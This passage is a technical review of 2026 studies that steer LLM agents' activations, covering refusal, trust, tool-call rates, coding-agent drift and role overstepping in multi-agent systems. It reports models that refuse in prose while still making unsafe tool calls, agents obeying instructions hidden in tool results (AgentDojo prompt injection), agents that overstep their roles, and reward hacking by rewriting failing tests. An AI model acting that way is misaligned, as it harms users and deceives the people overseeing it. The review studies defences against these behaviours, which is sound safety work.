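Pinto excluded two of the eight cells. One was OLMo-2-7B steered towards refusal, where the fitted half-effect strength was 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent. Including it would have added by far the largest increase in the study and a second example of a model that needs more strength in an agent.

The cause was that outputs became incoherent at the highest strength, 43, where only 2 of the agent's 200 outputs and none of the chat outputs were coherent. In the agent, the effect appeared in 99.5% of requests at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43. The fitted curve started high and descended, so its "half-effect strength" marked the point where outputs became incoherent. The data show the opposite result when read directly, with the effect first passing one half at a strength about 3.6 units lower in the agent than in chat.

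Pinto caught this with a check that compares the refusal vector with the random vectors. At each strength, Pinto measured the gap between the steered chat and agent results and subtracted the typical gap under random vectors. To pass, both half-effect strengths must lie below a ceiling, which is the first strength past the difference's peak at which the difference reaches zero. In the refusal-inducing cells for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the difference never reached zero at any strength tested, so there was no ceiling and passing the check is weaker evidence.

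### Where the difference comes from

The agent doesn't appear to lose the steering signal. Pinto measured how much of the added vector remained at the last layer. Across three model families, the agent had 83% to 116% as much as the chat model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal dipped slightly after each tool result but recovered during the next thought, and it did not fade over successive turns.

Most of the change seems to come from the instructions that tell the model to write in the ReAct format. Pinto added the parts of the scaffold to Qwen2.5-7B in stages, steering the model at each stage to remove refusals. The format instructions accounted for essentially all of the increase in T, while the agent role, the tool descriptions and the loop of tool results had no clear effect. The exact share is doubtful because the experiment relied on T at one steering strength. Format instructions also accounted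 for most of the change in Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B.

Steering Qwen only until the first tool result produced 42 points of the 47.5-point effect, and steering only afterwards produced none. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that whether a model refuses is largely determined before it has written much of a reasoning trace. But when Pinto copied only the altered states from the opening into an unsteered run on 40 requests, the effect was 2.5 points, compared with 50 under continuous steering.

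Several simpler explanations don't fit the results well:

- If the residual stream were larger in an agent, a fixed vector would be relatively weaker there. But this would shift every model in the same direction, and Llama moved the opposite way from the others.
- The vector acts on more tokens in an agent run. When Pinto matched the stages at which it acted in the two conditions, most of the difference remained.
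- The chat system prompt contained an instruction that favoured compliance, and the agent's prompt did not. That might explain why Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B started refusing at a lower strength in the agent. But it should also have made refusals harder to remove there, and in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B they were easier to remove.

### Two predictors that failed

Developers could avoid a lot of testing if a measurement that takes little compute predicted the right steering strength for an agent. Pinto tried two predictors. The first was how much the scaffold changes a model's refusals without steering, on the theory that if a model already refuses less in the agent, steering should remove its remaining refusals more easily. Yi-1.5-9B did not fit this theory. Without steering, it refused 52 points less in the agent than in chat, but steering had less than half as much effect in the agent as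 in chat.

The second predictor measured how the vector shifts the model's predictions before it generates any text. It estimated the difference in half-effect strength for each of four models from the other three, with an average error of 0.28 units, compared with 9.39 for guessing the average of the other models. Pinto then recorded a prediction for Gemma-3-12B before running the test, and it failed both criteria set in advance. The earlier success had depended on one way of scaling the measurement. With every alternative that Pinto considered defensible, the predictor did worse than guessing the average.

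An almost perfect fit to four models was therefore of little use. For now, the only reliable way to find an agent's half-effect strength is to test a range of strengths in that agent.

### Short runs and no measure of task success

These results come from a single-author preprint, and Pinto discloses that an automated research loop ran the experiments. In the revision, Pinto is unusually open about the work's errors, reporting for example that a measure of refusal meant to control for answer length still depends on it. The large number of disclosed errors is also a reason to want an independent replication before relying on the exact numbers.

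The models have only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and most are from 2024. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, in 1,800 agent runs. It had no matching chat condition, so we can't tell from it whether the scaffold changed the effect of a given steering strength.

Pinto's agent runs were also short. At the half-effect strength, at least 73% of Llama's runs lasted five turns, but in one of the accepted cells this can be confirmed from the records for only 4%. Pinto recomputed the KV cache at every turn, so the results don't cover servers that keep steered states between turns. Because refusal is usually determined at the start, a refusal test would reveal little about damage that builds up over hundreds of steps.

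Pinto measured refusal but not whether the agent completed useful work, which is the most important gap. The dummy tools returned the same results whatever the model did, so there was no real task to fail. A developer would also need a curve of task success against steering strength in each setting. If the scaffold shifted the refusal and task-success curves by the same proportion, adjusting the strength would restore the balance between them found in chat. But if Llama needed 21% more strength to refuse while its task success began to fall at the same strength as in chat, the range of usable strengths would shrink, and in a model where that range was already narrow, it could disappear.

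## Steering whether and how a model calls tools

Agents do most of their work through tool calls. Pinto's experiment could not show whether steering made those calls worse, but several other studies from 2026 scored the calls directly.

### What can go wrong in a tool call

To call a tool, a model writes the tool's name and some arguments in a fixed format, and the scaffold returns the result. This can fail in five ways:

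- **Needless call:** the model uses a tool when it could have answered without one, which costs time and money.
- **Missed call:** the model answers from memory when it needed to look something up.
- **Wrong tool:** the model sends a sum to a search engine, for example.
- **Malformed call:** the arguments are missing or invalid, or the scaffold can't read the call at all.
- **Misused result:** the model ignores a correct result, believes a false one, or obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in it.

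A call can also avoid all of these and still be harmful, such as one that retrieves a patient's record without permission.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, steered models to stop harmful calls. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, steered how far a model trusts its users and tools. Two other groups changed how often a model calls tools: Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, and Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether agents accept false results and tried steering as one remedy. None of them measured everything:

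| Study | What it scores | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Harmful calls, and whether benign requests lead to any call | One response, with no calls executed |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Whole tasks, without separating the kinds of failure, and obedience to hidden instructions | Several calls, with no turn count reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Needless, missed and malformed calls, and wrong tools | One response of at most 128 tokens |
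| Chen and colleagues | How often the model calls, which tool it picks, and accuracy with live search | About one search per question |
| Yang and colleagues | Acceptance of false results | Repeated calls allowed |

### Refusing in words but not in actions

Gupta and colleagues wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions. In the first, the model had no tools. In the second, it had five tools suited to the subject, such as one for retrieving patient records or starting a bank transfer. The third kept the same tools and added jailbreak-style pressure. They also wrote a matching set of benign requests. A program checked every tool call against rules for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health information or leaving an approval field empty.

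Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools. Without added pressure, this was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral-7B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13% for Gemma-3-27B and 10% for Command-R-7B. Command-R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

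In one run, Gemma wrote that it would not search for a privileged legal file, but its output included the tool call. A test that checked only the prose would have counted this as a refusal.

The tools may not fully explain the gap. The prompts in the tool versions were also worded differently because they named specific tools, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools.

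### A weaker refusal signal

To look for an internal cause, Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal vector for each model from the chat prompts and measured the residual stream's projection onto it just before the model replied. In four of the five models, all except Llama, the average projection was lower when tools were available. Across all five, requests that led to unsafe calls had lower projections than requests that didn't in 76% to 86% of pairs.

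Pinto found that a scaffold made several models respond more strongly to an added refusal vector. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding because they measured how much of the direction was present before any steering.

They then tested whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls. If p is the projection on the matching chat prompt, they applied

h ← h + (p − h·v)v

to the run with tools, which sets its projection to p. If the weaker signal were the main cause, this should have prevented most of the unsafe calls.

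| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call | Unsafe share of the remaining calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma, which had made only about 40 such calls. The signal therefore seems to be at most a partial cause.

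The audit *When Does Correction Become Repair?* raises the question of whether changing a tool call also corrects it. Here it usually didn't, because most of the prevented calls were not replaced by another call. That is a good outcome for a harmful request, but an intervention that suppresses calls might also suppress legitimate ones.

### Stopping harmful calls also stops legitimate ones

Gupta and colleagues checked for this by adding the refusal vector at increasing strengths. Each cell in the table starts with the unsteered model and moves to higher strengths, leaving out those at which at least a quarter of the outputs were degenerate.

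| Model | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe call | Unsafe share of calls on harmful requests | Benign requests that led to any call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 39% → 24% | 88% → 80% → 76% | 66% → 63% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% → 17% → 1% | 70% → 56% → 25% | 51% → 52% → 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% → 36% → 2% | 67% → 73% → 80% | 93% → 71% → 12% |
| Command-R-7B | 12% → 4% | 96% → 88% | 42% → 40% |
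| Gemma-3-27B | 12% → 4% | 77% → 78% | 39% → 7% |

No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls without heavy losses elsewhere. In Mistral and Llama, the steering strength that came closest to removing nearly all of them also removed about nine in ten calls on benign requests. Steering mainly changed how often a model called a tool, and most of the calls it still made on harmful requests were unsafe.

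Weaker steering looks more promising. At the lowest strength, Mistral made over a third fewer unsafe calls and no fewer calls on benign requests. Command-R made two thirds fewer unsafe calls and almost as many calls on benign requests as before, although its refusals of benign requests rose from 3% to 18%.

The last column is only a crude measure of useful work, because it counts a call to the wrong tool as a success and a good written answer as a failure. At the higher strength, Qwen's tool-call rate on benign requests fell by 18 percentage points but its refusal rate rose by only 8, so the model may have answered some of those requests without calling a tool.

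Poor vectors may also partly explain the results. When Gupta and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Qwen, its refusal rate on harmful chat requests rose from 78% to 94%, when it should have fallen. Only Command-R's vector passed a standard check that removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. A better vector might separate harmful calls from legitimate ones more cleanly. Llama's figures need particular caution because its unsteered rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main test, 52% in this one and 61% in the test that restored the signal.

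Compared with a neutral prompt, a system prompt with explicit safety reminders lowered the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama, and from 63% to 39% in Qwen. A fair comparison with steering would also need the prompt's effect on benign calls.

### Steering how far a model trusts its input

Lasnier and colleagues steered trust, which they define as acting on a claim the model can't check, instead of refusal. They generated 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies that show different levels of trust in the user. In one conversation, the user says they have told the other volunteers on a project to delete their local copies of the code, and asks for a command to overwrite the shared version. The trusting reply gives a command that always overwrites it, while the distrustful reply gives one that stops if somebody has added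 new work.

The researchers trained one vector per layer instead of subtracting averages. Let T be the log of the factor by which steering changes the probability of the trusting reply, and D the same for the distrustful reply. Training minimises

−ln σ(dβ(T − D))

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and d is +1 or −1 at random. When d is +1, training adds the vectors and the loss falls as the trusting reply becomes relatively more likely. When d is −1, training subtracts them and the loss falls as the distrustful reply becomes relatively more likely. For some models, a further term keeps the trusting reply probable in absolute terms.

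In the agent tests, the vectors were applied to every user message and tool result, but not to anything the model wrote. One test was AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as laundering money or posting a fake video of a politician, that take several tool calls. Each task has a benign counterpart, and a rubric gives partial credit. The table shows the scores without steering and at strengths of −1 and −2, where negative values reduce trust.

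| Model | Score on harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.6 → 21.3 → 16.3 | 68.6 → 64.2 → 54.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29.5 → 27.9 → 26.9 | 74.8 → 73.9 → 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.4 → 44.5 → 41.9 | 48.7 → 47.6 → 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.5 → 16.4 → 11.2 | 44.8 → 41.4 → 35.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.4 → 3.8 → 1.7 | 30.3 → 18.4 → 7.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.9 → 12.0 → 7.1 | 41.7 → 34.8 → 23.9 |

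Llama-3.1-70B had the best balance between lowering the harmful score and preserving the benign score. At a strength of −1, its harmful score fell by over a third and its benign score by about 8%. In OLMo-3-7B, a strength of −2 cut both scores by more than three quarters, so the drop in its harmful score is little evidence that steering made the model safer.

OLMo's loss did not show up in its refusal rates. It refused about 11% of benign tasks with or without steering, and steering slightly reduced its refusals of harmful tasks, from 61% to 55%. The steered model may have stopped partway through tasks to ask for confirmation, as Qwen3.5-27B did in one of the published examples. In an automated test with nobody to reply, this would leave the task unfinished.

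A function-calling benchmark would not have revealed the problem either. OLMo-3-7B's score on BFCL, which has 1,840 problems in the version used here, fell only from 51.3% to 48.6%. This is good evidence that a model can still write correct calls but fail at tasks that need several of them. However, the same model's score rose from 21.6% to 33.2% on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service conversations with tools. This is weaker evidence, because the test had only 50 tasks and each score's 95% confidence interval is over 20 points wide.

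Lasnier and colleagues also steered Qwen3.5-9B with an ordinary refusal vector. Its benign score fell from 68.6 to 27.4 in one direction and to 4.8 in the other. Harmful behaviour also decreased whether the vector was added or subtracted, so the steering probably just impaired the agent's general ability to carry out tasks.

### Hidden instructions in tool results

The trust vectors worked better against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. The researchers tested this with AgentDojo, in which a tool result for a benign user task contains a malicious instruction, such as to transfer money. In Qwen3.5-9B, the attack succeeded in 14.3% of cases without steering, 7.6% at a steering strength of −1 and 1.1% at −2. Without attacks, the agent completed 67.7%, 67.0% and 58.0% of tasks at the same three settings. The weaker steering roughly halved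 the attack success rate with little apparent drop in task completion, although with 96 tasks the true drop could be several points.

The benefit depended on steering the tool results. When the researchers steered only the user's messages at −2, the attack succeeded in 21.2% of cases, more often than without steering. They suggest that a model that trusts its user less may rely more on its tools. Applying such a vector to the wrong part of the context could therefore make an agent less safe.

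### The same steering with thinking on

Lasnier and colleagues ran their main experiments with thinking mode off, but turned it on for Qwen3.5-9B in a further test on AgentHarm. Steering at a strength of −2 lowered the benign score by 5.0 points with thinking on (from 73.7 to 68.7) and by 14.6 points with it off. They think reasoning probably limits the damage.

But the researchers did not steer the reasoning trace, so the model could work out what to do in tokens that received no vector. Steering could still affect the trace indirectly, because the model attended to steered user messages and tool results while writing it. An every-token intervention would also steer the trace itself, so the result doesn't show that reasoning protects a model against every-token steering.

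The evidence is limited even for this kind of steering. It comes from one model, and the test with thinking on also allowed about 16,000 output tokens instead of 4,000. The 9.6-point gap between the two losses is only about two standard errors if the four scores are independent and about equally uncertain, although using the same tasks throughout probably makes the gap more reliable than that. The trace might also have weakened the steering as a whole. The harmful score still moved in the expected direction with thinking on, but a developer would need to check whether it moved as far as it did with thinking off.

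### One edit to correct missed calls

Wang and colleagues built the Activation Steering Adapter for models that don't call a tool when they need one. A simple classifier trained on the middle-layer states of Qwen2.5-1.5B almost perfectly distinguished requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, yet the model called a tool on only 11% of the requests that needed one.

Their method acts once, at the last token of the prompt:

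1. A classifier assigns the request to maths, code, search or translation.
2. A second classifier estimates the probability that the request needs a tool.
3. If the probability is high, the method adds a steering vector for that subject and a general one. If it is low, the method subtracts them. In between, it does nothing.

The edit is

h ← h + gα(v_subject + βv_general)

where g is 1, −1 or 0 and β sets the weight of the general vector. The published rates match a test set of 96 requests that needed a tool and 96 that didn't, so the results at the best strength convert to these counts:

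| | No steering | Activation Steering Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Calls on requests that needed a tool | 11 of 96 | 34 of 96 |
| Calls on requests that didn't | 14 of 96 | 5 of 96 |
| Calls that named a permitted tool | 24 of 25 | 29 of 39 |
| Requests that needed a tool and got a valid call | 10 of 96 | 27 of 96 |

The edit tripled the number of needed calls the model made and cut needless ones by about two thirds, but the model still missed nearly two thirds of the calls it should have made. Without the gate, it called a tool on half of the requests that didn't need one.

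The extra calls were also less reliable. Without steering, one call in 25 named a tool that wasn't permitted for the subject, compared with ten in 39 with steering. The share of calls in a valid format fell from 100% to 88% or 95% (the paper gives both figures). Wang and colleagues say the method preserves the validity of outputs, which is too generous. Errors in assigning the subject explain some of the wrong tool names, but 20% of calls were still wrong when the researchers supplied the correct subject. Steering may not have caused all of the remaining errors. The few calls that the unsteered model made were probably the easiest ones, so we would expect the additional calls to succeed less often.

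A valid call can also be incorrect. The checks require the arguments to be present and in the right format, so a calculator call with the wrong sum would pass.

With steering, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 72% of the needed tool calls, up from 44%. These figures use the best steering strength for each subject, so they probably overstate the effect somewhat, for the same reason as the capping results. Steering had no effect on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that never called tools.

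If the classifier really is almost perfect, the scaffold could use it to insert or block the marker that opens a tool call. This would be simpler than changing activations and might work better. In the REACT experiments on reasoning traces, inserting the next word reproduced nearly all of the effect of editing the state.

### Turning the call rate up and down

Chen and colleagues added their vector at every position, so their experiment is closer to a safety intervention applied at every token. To compute the vector, they measured the probability that the model's first token would open a tool call for each question. They subtracted the average state on the questions with the lowest probabilities from the average on those with the highest.

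In Qwen3-4B, a steering strength of 2 raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 7% to 82%, and a strength of −2 lowered it to zero. This steering disrupted the choice of tool much less than the Activation Steering Adapter did. At a strength of 2, all calls on factual questions went to the search tool, 99% of calls on maths problems went to the calculator, and 90% of calls on text and date puzzles went to Python. Malformed calls appeared at a strength of 3 in one of the three settings. At high strengths, two other models, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b, began to name tools that didn't exist.

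With live search, steering raised accuracy on factual questions from 29% to 56%, and the model made about 1.1 searches per question. The test favoured steering because the questions came from the most obscure tenth of the dataset, where a model is least likely to know the answer. At a steering strength of 2, the other four models called a tool on every question, including school maths problems, and many of those calls were probably unnecessary.

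A safety vector that overlapped with this direction would change how often an agent uses its tools. Such an overlap might explain some of the legitimate calls that disappeared in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Computing the cosine similarity between the two vectors in the same model would test for overlap and take little compute.

### Believing false results

Yang and colleagues studied how 14 models respond to altered tool results. The tool was a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, or a program that ran code. When a search returned a plausible wrong answer, the models repeated it 68% of the time on average, and 56% of the time even on questions they answered correctly without the tool.

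Activation steering made some models less likely to accept false tool results and improved their accuracy, but the effect depended on the model and the steering strength, and poorly tuned steering lowered performance. Instructions to verify results were more dependable. They made agents less likely to accept false results from all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

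Lasnier and colleagues' trust vectors might also help when tools return false facts, but their test used hidden instructions instead. Steering a model to distrust its tools could also make it ignore correct results, so an experimenter would need to test both correct and false results, as Yang and colleagues did.

### After the first call

Most of these runs end after one or a few tool calls. The longest steered runs are from Lasnier and colleagues, whose published examples contain no more than about seven calls. By comparison, the coding runs in Meek and colleagues' study of reward hacking lasted up to 120 turns.

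A short test can make an intervention look worse than it is. If a steered agent names a tool that doesn't exist, the scaffold normally returns an error, and the agent can try again. If the agent fails to call a tool when it should, it can make the call on the next turn. The agents in Duan and colleagues' study fixed about half of their errors, so getting the tool name wrong in a quarter of calls might mostly just slow an agent down.

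Harmful calls are different because an agent often can't undo a bank transfer or a leaked record. At the lowest strength, steering cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests. If an attacker could make ten such requests during one task and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe call would fall only from about 96% to 84%. The outcomes probably aren't independent, since a model that refuses one request is likely to refuse similar ones, so the benefit over a whole task could be larger or smaller. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure that benefit, because they gave the model each request separately and never executed its calls.

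## Steering coding agents and groups of agents over long runs

Software engineering tasks take longer than the tool-use tests above, lasting from 10 to more than 200 turns in the coding benchmarks below. In 2026 several groups steered agents through whole tasks of this kind, and the agents did better than without steering. But the researchers built these interventions to make agents more successful, so the results are weaker evidence about interventions built for safety than they seem.

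### Overthinking and overacting

In *TACT*, Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to stop coding agents from getting worse over long trajectories, focusing on two patterns. An agent is *overthinking* when it keeps reasoning about information it already has, for example by repeatedly explaining the same error message to itself. It is *overacting* when it makes tool calls without taking in recent results or gathering new evidence, for example by rerunning a failing test without changing the code.

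The researchers labelled the steps of agent trajectories as overthinking, overacting or calibrated (neither). They found two *drift axes* in the residual stream, one pointing from calibrated steps towards overthinking and the other from calibrated steps towards overacting. When a drifted step (overthinking or overacting) is paired with a calibrated one, the drifted step lies further along the corresponding axis about 90% of the time.

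That is good separation, but an intervention based on it will still miss many drifted steps and correct many calibrated ones. Suppose one step in ten is drifted, and the positions of drifted and calibrated steps follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 5% of the calibrated steps then catches about 57% of the drifted ones, and about 44% of the flagged steps are calibrated. The correction therefore has to be mild enough not to harm calibrated steps.

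A labeller that knows a run failed may label reasonable steps as drift, and the axis will then partly measure how hard the task was. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), an earlier study of 19 models, guarded against this by hiding each task's outcome from the evaluator that scored overthinking. The overthinking axis might also overlap with the direction Du and colleagues found for longer reasoning traces.

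### Pulling a drifted state back

Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, rebuilt TACT from its published description because the official code was not yet public. Their version steers 10 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.5-27B. At each of these layers it computes

z = D(h − μ) / σ

where μ is the average state in a calibration set, D projects onto the two drift axes, and σ is the standard deviation along each axis. The result is a pair of numbers that give the state's distance from the average in standard deviations. TACT has two variants, which change each number as follows:

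Cap: z ← clip(z, −k, k)

Gate: z ← z + λ(clip(z, −k, k) − z)

The clip function leaves a number alone if it lies between −k and k, and otherwise moves it to the nearer boundary. In the Gate variant, λ sets how much of that correction to apply. With k = 2, the two variants would treat four states like this:

| z before | Cap | Gate, λ = 0.5 | Gate, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
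| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | −2 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The two variants are the same at λ = 1. Sui and colleagues got their best results with the Gate variant at λ = 1.5, which pushes a drifted state back past the boundary, so a state that has drifted further ends up closer to the centre.

The band also has two sides, so TACT pulls back states that lie unusually far from overthinking as well, whereas Lu and colleagues' cap on the Assistant Axis sets only a floor. If the positions followed a bell curve, about 5% of states would fall outside two standard deviations on each axis, and roughly 9% would do so on at least one axis if the axes were independent. TACT therefore leaves most states unchanged at any given layer, which may be one reason it does not disrupt long runs.

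### Results on coding benchmarks

Sui and colleagues compared steered and unsteered agents on SWE-bench Verified (real issues from software projects), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and CLAW-Eval. Steering raised the average share of tasks solved by 5.8 percentage points with Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points with Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and cut the number of steps needed to solve a task by up to 26%.

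An independent test is worth more than usual here, because small changes to an agent's set-up can move its scores. Luan and colleagues used the settings that Sui and colleagues had reported as best and ran Qwen3.5-27B in a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| TACT-Cap | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| TACT-Gate | 57.0% | 30.3% |
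| TACT-Cap with adaptive settings | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| TACT-Gate with adaptive settings | 63.0% | 32.6% |

Both variants beat the unsteered agent on both benchmarks, as in the original study, but the gains are uncertain. Of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, the Cap variant solved 29 and the unsteered agent solved 25. That difference is about 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points if the runs are independent.

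The 7-point gain on SWE-bench Verified would be a little over two standard errors if Luan and colleagues used all 500 tasks. But they may have used a subset of 100, which would make the gain only about one standard error. Every SWE-bench score they report is a whole percentage, and only one in five of the possible scores on 500 tasks would be.

The replication is stronger evidence that the intervention did no serious harm than that it helped, and the true gain may be close to zero. The intervention acted at ten layers throughout these runs, and the scores would have dropped a lot if it had steadily corrupted the agent's work.

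Luan and colleagues also tested whether one strength suits every task. They ran the Gate variant with five values of λ on four issues from Astropy, an astronomy library. All five settings solved the first issue and none solved the second. λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 2 solved the third, and only 1.5 solved the fourth. They conclude that a single strength is unlikely to be best for all tasks. That may be true, but luck could easily produce this pattern. If every setting had a 50% chance of solving an issue, at least one of the five would solve it 97% of the time.

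Their own method, in the last two rows of the table, chooses among eight settings (of k for the Cap variant and λ for Gate) at every turn. It favours settings predicted to keep the state well inside the band, and it adjusts these preferences after each task based on the outcome. Luan and colleagues credit the higher scores to this combination. Yet their proof implies that, during a task, the predictions can change a setting's probability by at most a fifth from its starting value, and that the agent keeps the same setting throughout the task at least two thirds of the time. With the Cap variant, the method gained three points on SWE-bench and two tasks on Terminal-Bench over a fixed setting, which could well be chance.

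### Whether the direction matters

Luan and colleagues compared TACT with no steering and with other ways of choosing its strength, but not with equally large corrections along random axes. This control matters because an agent stuck in a loop might benefit from almost any disturbance. If random axes helped just as much, the drift axes would not explain the gains.

The axes' accuracy as detectors doesn't show that steering along them would work. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a classifier could predict fairly well, from the last dozen tokens of an agent's reasoning, how decided the agent was about its next action. But adding a direction associated with a particular action switched the agent to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal length. Even replacing the entire 12-token state with one from another run redirected the agent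 in only 20.8% of cases.

A study of trip-planning agents has a partial substitute for the random control. In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a failure in which an agent submits a polished, complete-looking plan that breaks some of the user's firm requirements. They compared Qwen3-14B's states at these submissions with its states at equally polished submissions that met the requirements, and took the difference as a direction for *late-stage pressure*. Both groups are final submissions, so the direction can't simply represent "submit now".

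They then steered the first few tokens of an action at selected points in recorded runs. Steering against the direction raised the average plan score from 0.21 to 0.25, and steering along it lowered the score to 0.17. A generic disturbance would probably have moved the score the same way in both cases, so the direction itself seems to matter. At risky points, steering against the direction also raised the share of runs that kept working instead of submitting, from 28% to 38%. At points where the agent was already making progress, it always kept working.

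Adding text to the context worked better than steering. When Chen and colleagues added a summary of the unmet requirements and a list of next steps, 87% of the risky runs kept working. The comparison is unfair, since the summary included information about what was missing that the vector could not provide. Their final method uses both: it does nothing when a detector measures low pressure, steers at moderate pressure, and reorganises the unmet requirements in text when pressure is high.

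### Keeping each agent to its role

In a multi-agent system, one agent's mistakes become another agent's input. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) steered such systems to reduce *role overstepping*, in which an agent does another agent's work. They used ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents with roles such as chief executive, programmer and code reviewer build software together.

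For each role, they took a set of subtasks and ran each one through the model with and without the role's instructions. The average difference in the state at the last token is the role vector v. They also trained a linear classifier to estimate the probability p that an agent is overstepping, using finished outputs that did and didn't overstep. At every generated token they then applied

h ← h + αpv

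so the intervention is always on but grows stronger as the estimated risk rises. They built the vectors and detectors from one set of software tasks and tested them on another.

The code reviewer in ChatDev may only comment and suggest revisions. In one example, it was asked to review a program that was supposed to present cultural facts. Without steering, the reviewer correctly noted that the main feature was missing and suggested changes, but then announced an updated version and started writing the code itself. The detector's estimate had begun to rise before the reviewer started on the code, early enough to intervene. With steering, the reviewer found the same fault and listed what the programmer should add, without writing any code. The detector's estimate was relatively high near the end of this review, which strengthened the steering at the point where the unsteered reviewer had started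 writing code.

The main test used 1,200 software requests. These are the results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B, where quality is an average of scores for completeness, executability and consistency:

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality (0–1) | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 s | 37,700 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 s | 31,900 |
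| Check each output and regenerate | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 s | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 s | 26,100 |
| Steering, on or off | 9.8% | 0.822 | 237 s | 27,600 |
| Steering, fixed strength | 5.9% | 0.821 | 207 s | 22,800 |
| Steering, scaled by the detector | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 s | 24,300 |

Scaled steering raised quality by about 8 points and cut the time by more than a third. Putting examples of good and bad behaviour in the prompt, which is easier than steering, produced about 70% of that quality gain but left far more overstepping. Steering raised quality by 7 to 8 points across both systems and both models that Yang and colleagues tested (the other model was Llama-3.1-8B).

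The fixed-strength row is the most useful one here because it describes ordinary every-token steering across a full workflow. Quality rose well above the unsteered level, so constant steering clearly didn't ruin the work. But quality was 1.8 points lower than with scaled steering, even though agents overstepped less. The same happened in MetaGPT with Llama, where the gap was 1.9 points. Yang and colleagues also saw fixed-strength steering occasionally make agents that had been keeping to their roles produce meaningless output. Constant steering therefore seems to have done some damage, which was hidden by the larger benefit of reduced overstepping.

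The runs were also long mainly because several agents took part. A whole task took 24,000 to 38,000 tokens, with or without scaled steering, while a single agent used roughly 80,000 in Meek and colleagues' coding runs.

### Steering for success and steering for safety

The effect of any of these interventions on task success has two parts:

change in success = benefit from less of the targeted behaviour − damage to everything else

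Overthinking, early submission and role overstepping all tend to make tasks fail, so reducing them helps. TACT's gain of 5.8 points could come from a benefit of about 6 points with almost no damage, or from a benefit of about 12 points with about 6 points of damage, and the total doesn't show which.

A safety intervention usually gets no such benefit on ordinary work. Steering an agent away from leaking customer records won't help it fix bugs if it was never going to leak them. The first term is then close to zero, so nothing offsets any damage from the steering. The first term can even be negative, because some unsafe behaviour raises the score. For example, an agent can pass a failing test by rewriting it, so steering against reward hacking should lower the measured success rate on tasks where the agent had been cheating.

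Shorter runs can also hide damage. In the earlier example of a 200-step task, a small drop in the reliability of each step cut success from about 37% to 20%. If the intervention also removed 26% of the steps, success would be about 30%, which would hide most of the loss. A safety intervention that left the number of steps unchanged, or added a few checks, would not offset the drop in reliability this way.

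How researchers choose settings adds to the difference. Sui and colleagues searched for the values of k and λ that solved the most tasks, so they would have discarded settings that harmed performance. A safety team has to choose a strength that prevents enough harm, which may be well above the strength that impairs the agent least. Luan and colleagues' adaptive method would worsen this conflict if a developer applied it unchanged to a safety intervention. Because it learns only from task success, it would tend towards the setting that interfered least with the agent's work, which could also be the one that offered the least protection.

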